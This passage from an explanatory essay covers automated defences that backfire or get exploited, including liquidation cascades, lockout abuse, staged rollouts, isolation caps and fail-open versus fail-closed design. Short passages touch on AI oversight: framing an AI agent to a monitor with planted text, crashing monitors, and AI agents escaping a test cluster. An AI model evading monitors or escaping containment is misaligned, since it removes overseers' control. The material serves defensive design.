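Companies that automatically cut off suspicious partners could cause a similar cascade. If a payment firm isolates itself from a bank, the bank's systems may produce a burst of errors that looks like an attack to its other partners, which then cut it off too. Customers would be unable to pay for anything, even though each company had protected itself.

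### Forced sales in crypto markets

Cryptocurrency exchanges also have an automatic protection that can spread losses from one customer to others. Many customers trade with borrowed money. Someone who deposits $1,000 to bet $10,000 on a rising price loses the whole deposit if the price falls by 10%. To avoid covering further losses, the exchange sells the customer's position before the deposit runs out. The sale lowers the price a little more, which can force the exchange to sell other customers' positions.

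This happened on a large scale on 10 October 2025. CryptoSlate's *Weekend ‘Crypto Black Friday’ liquidation cascade* puts the forced sales and purchases at $19 to $20 billion in 24 hours. Amberdata, a data company, counted $9.89 billion over 14 hours, 70% of it within 40 minutes. *Slippage-at-Risk (SaR)* (2026) reports that on one exchange, Hyperliquid, $2.1 billion of forced trades in 12 minutes left losses of $304.5 million that customers' deposits couldn't cover.

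Exchanges then used a second defence, automatic deleveraging, which closes other traders' positions at prices that keep the exchange solvent. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) points out that these traders can be solvent themselves. Closing their positions can also leave them exposed to the crash if, for example, they own a coin and have bet on its price falling as insurance.

The size of a cascade depends on how much further selling each sale causes. If every dollar of forced sales leads to another *g* dollars, and *g* is below 1, the total for each initial dollar is

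1 + *g* + *g*² + … = 1 / (1 − *g*)

At *g* = 0.5 the total is $2, and at 0.9 it is $10. At 1 or above, the selling continues until there are no more positions to close. *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (2026) describes the branching as "subcritical", meaning *g* was below 1. If so, the forced sales multiplied the effect of an outside shock (news about tariffs) but couldn't have kept going by themselves.

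Under the formula, a small reduction in *g* can make a big difference. Lowering it from 0.9 to 0.8 halves the total. An exchange might lower *g* by closing only part of a customer's position at first, although it would take more risk while it waited to close the rest. The same reasoning applies to companies that cut each other off, where *g* is the average number of further disconnections that each disconnection causes.

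### Provoking the defence on purpose

Many login systems lock an account after several wrong passwords. This stops a thief from guessing indefinitely, but it also lets anyone who knows a username lock out its owner. If a company's security staff are locked out this way during a break-in, it helps the intruder. A system can instead slow down guesses from unfamiliar devices while letting the owner log in from their usual laptop, which protects the password and leaves much less opportunity for abuse.

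Traffic filters have a similar weakness if they trust the sender's address on a message. An attacker who forges a customer's address on harmful traffic can get the filter to block the customer. An attacker might also get a monitor to suspend an honest AI agent by planting suspicious text in a document the agent reads. In all these cases, the attacker only needs to make the victim look guilty, which can be much easier than breaking in.

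Attackers can also get in through the defence itself. *The Spread of the Witty Worm* (Shannon and Moore, 2004) describes how a worm spread in March 2004 through a flaw in firewall products from Internet Security Systems. It infected nearly every machine running the company's software, about 12,000 in all, according to the San Diego Supercomputer Center's news page (SDSC, 2004). In SDSC's *CAIDA Researchers Track the Wicked Witty Worm* (2004), Shannon calls it the first widespread internet worm designed to do damage. Machines without the firewall were safe from Witty, though more exposed to other attacks. Security software usually has extensive control over a computer, so a flaw in it can be worse than a flaw in an ordinary program.

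Some people exploit a defence for profit rather than to do damage. To calm the market, the Shenzhen stock exchange limited the rise in a share's price to 10% a day. *Daily Price Limits and Destructive Market Behavior* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2017) shows, using records of individual accounts, that large investors tended to buy on the day a share reached this limit and sell the next day.

Suppose a share starts the day at 10 yuan and investors would pay 11.50. The limit stops the price at 11, so anyone who manages to buy at 11 can hope to sell for more the next morning. *Daily Price Limits and the Magnet Effect* (2017) concludes that the large investors pushed prices up to the limit. This makes it a deliberate version of the magnet effect that people feared from China's 2016 circuit breaker. Trading records show who bought and sold but not why, and some of these investors may simply have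 expected the rise to continue. Either way, the limit gave them a predictable opportunity, and their buying made prices rise faster.

### Releasing changes in stages

If CrowdStrike had first sent its July update to 1% of the affected machines and stopped when they crashed, about 85,000 machines would have gone down instead of 8.5 million. The company now releases these updates to successively larger groups, waiting after each stage to look for problems. It can withdraw a faulty update, and customers can choose when to receive new ones.

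Releasing updates in stages makes most customers wait longer for protection. Suppose one update in 10,000 crashes every machine that receives it, at £500 a machine. Crashes then cost an average of 5p per machine for each update released to everyone at once. Suppose also that the attack that the update guards against hits one unprotected machine in a million each hour and costs £50,000 each time. Each hour of delay then also costs an average of 5p per machine, so a one-hour wait would about break even if it caught all the faulty updates. If the attack were ten times as common, the wait should be no longer than six minutes.

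Six minutes may be enough to catch an update that crashes machines immediately, if software is counting the machines that stop reporting. Slower faults are harder to catch. Microsoft said its worldwide outage on 11 November 2026 came partly from a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing over the summer. No practical waiting period would have revealed a fault like that.

Releasing a software patch in stages also creates a risk, because attackers can work backwards from the patch to the flaw it fixes. Grantham-Philips and colleagues cite a Google report that attackers use AI to do this. The first group to receive a patch may therefore include someone who uses it to attack everyone still waiting. A company could reduce this risk by choosing trusted organisations for the first stage, or by releasing the patch to everyone else quickly once the first machines have restarted safely.

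### Keeping each action small and reversible

A narrow action, such as locking one login, does little harm if it is a mistake, but it can be slow against an intruder who has several ways in. If the intruder has ten stolen logins and the defence finds one every two minutes, the last one stays open for 20 minutes. Disconnecting the whole office would end the access immediately.

An action is only reversible if the means of reversing it still work afterwards. CrowdStrike could withdraw its update within 78 minutes, but a machine stuck in a crash loop couldn't respond. One remedy is for each machine to keep its last working configuration and return to it automatically after a failed start. The machine would miss the newest protection for a while, which is usually much better than not working at all.

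### Capping how much the defence can shut down

A company with 5,000 machines could rate-limit its defence by letting the software isolate at most 50 machines an hour without a person's approval. If a faulty rule flagged every machine, isolating all of them would take 100 hours, and staff would have plenty of time to notice.

A real outbreak could exceed the same cap. If the number of infected machines doubled every ten minutes, it would pass 50 in just under an hour, and the software would then have to leave some infected machines connected until someone raised the cap. The software should therefore alert a person well before it reaches the cap. An attacker could also use up the cap by setting off alarms on unimportant machines before attacking the valuable ones. Separate caps for servers and office computers would prevent this, as long as each is large enough for a real attack.

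Capping the number of machines the software may isolate isn't always the right limit, because some machines matter more than others. Losing 50 laptops in an office of 5,000 is a nuisance, but losing the only two servers that check passwords stops everyone's work. A rule that the software may never isolate the last working server of a pair would help prevent this.

Caps are harder to apply when many owners make separate decisions, as they did in Spain. No owner knew how many other power plants were about to disconnect. The owners could have agreed on settings beforehand, with short delays to let brief spikes pass. Each owner would then have accepted a little more risk to its equipment in return for a more stable grid.

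### Asking for independent confirmation

Requiring two detectors to agree can greatly reduce false alarms. In the earlier example, a company had a million harmless actions and ten harmful ones a day, and one detector raised about 1,000 false alarms. If a second detector is just as accurate and makes unrelated mistakes, both will wrongly flag the same action only about once a day. Together they will catch about eight of the ten harmful actions, while one detector alone would catch nine.

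| | False alarms a day | Harmful actions caught |
|---|---|---|
| One detector | 1,000 | 9.0 |
| Two that must agree, with unrelated mistakes | 1 | 8.1 |
| Two that must agree, with identical mistakes | 1,000 | 9.0 |

The last row is close to what happened at CrowdStrike, where the checker was built on the same wrong assumption about the number of values as the design. A small trial on real machines would have been a more independent check because it doesn't depend on anyone's assumptions about how the program works.

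Confirmation also makes the defence harder to trigger deliberately, since an attacker must fool both detectors. But the response has to wait for the slower detector. If that is a person, the wait could be several minutes during the day and much longer at night. The company can avoid most of this delay by requiring confirmation only before drastic steps, such as disconnecting a whole building.

### Practising the restart

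A mistaken shutdown does much less harm if people can reverse it quickly. Spain's high-voltage grid did not fully recover until about 4 a.m., more than 15 hours after the blackout began. Power Magazine reports that attempts to restart several regions from their own power plants failed, so operators had to bring in electricity from neighbouring areas. Telephone systems at some power plants and local network companies had also stopped working, which made the recovery harder to coordinate.

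The European panel recommended realistic restart tests at least every three years, and telephone links that work for 24 hours without mains power or the public network. A company that automates containment likewise needs its staff to be able to log in and talk to each other when the defence has cut off the main network, and they should practise this beforehand.

Restarting everything at once can cause a second failure. *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (Matishak, 2026) reports that NSA staff had to arrive at different times because logging in put the most strain on the recovering network. A gradual restart keeps some honest users waiting longer, but it is probably quicker than starting again. It also lets staff check each part of the network before reconnecting it, in case the alarm was real.

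### Failing open or failing closed

Sometimes the defence itself stops working, and the designer has to decide beforehand what should happen then. A system that *fails closed* blocks activity until the defence is working again. One that *fails open* lets activity continue without the usual checks. The better choice depends on what is at stake:

| System | If it fails closed | If it fails open | Sensible default |
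|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital records | Doctors can't see a patient's allergies or medicines | An intruder may read or copy records | Open for treating patients, closed for copying records in bulk |
| Stock exchange | Investors can't trade | Faulty orders can pile up unchecked | Closed for any broker whose checks have failed, open for the rest |
| AI test cluster | Researchers lose computing time | Agents may break out unnoticed | Closed |

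A hospital can't wait for a security team to restore access to its records, because a patient may need treatment within minutes. Letting doctors open one record at a time, with a log, preserves most of the benefit of access and limits what a thief can take. The records system itself should enforce the limit on bulk copying, so that the limit still holds when the security software fails.

If an exchange closed the whole market because one broker's checks had failed, it would unfairly stop everyone else from trading. But letting that broker keep trading could lead to losses like Knight Capital's. If the exchange's own price checks fail, it probably has to stop all trading, because it can no longer tell real prices from mistakes.

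An AI test has no patients or customers waiting for it. Suppose an hour's pause wastes £2,000 of computing time and an escape would cost £10 million. Failing closed is then cheaper if the chance of an escape in an unmonitored hour is above one in 5,000. For agents practising attacks with their usual safeguards switched off, it would be hard to be confident that the chance is lower.

Attackers may crash the monitor deliberately, which gives them unchecked access if the system fails open and shuts down the victim's business if it fails closed. Defenders also need a way through a system that has failed closed, or they may be unable to investigate, much as commercial models' safety filters blocked Hugging Face's staff. Giving a few responders separate emergency access solves this, but their accounts then become valuable targets and need tight limits.
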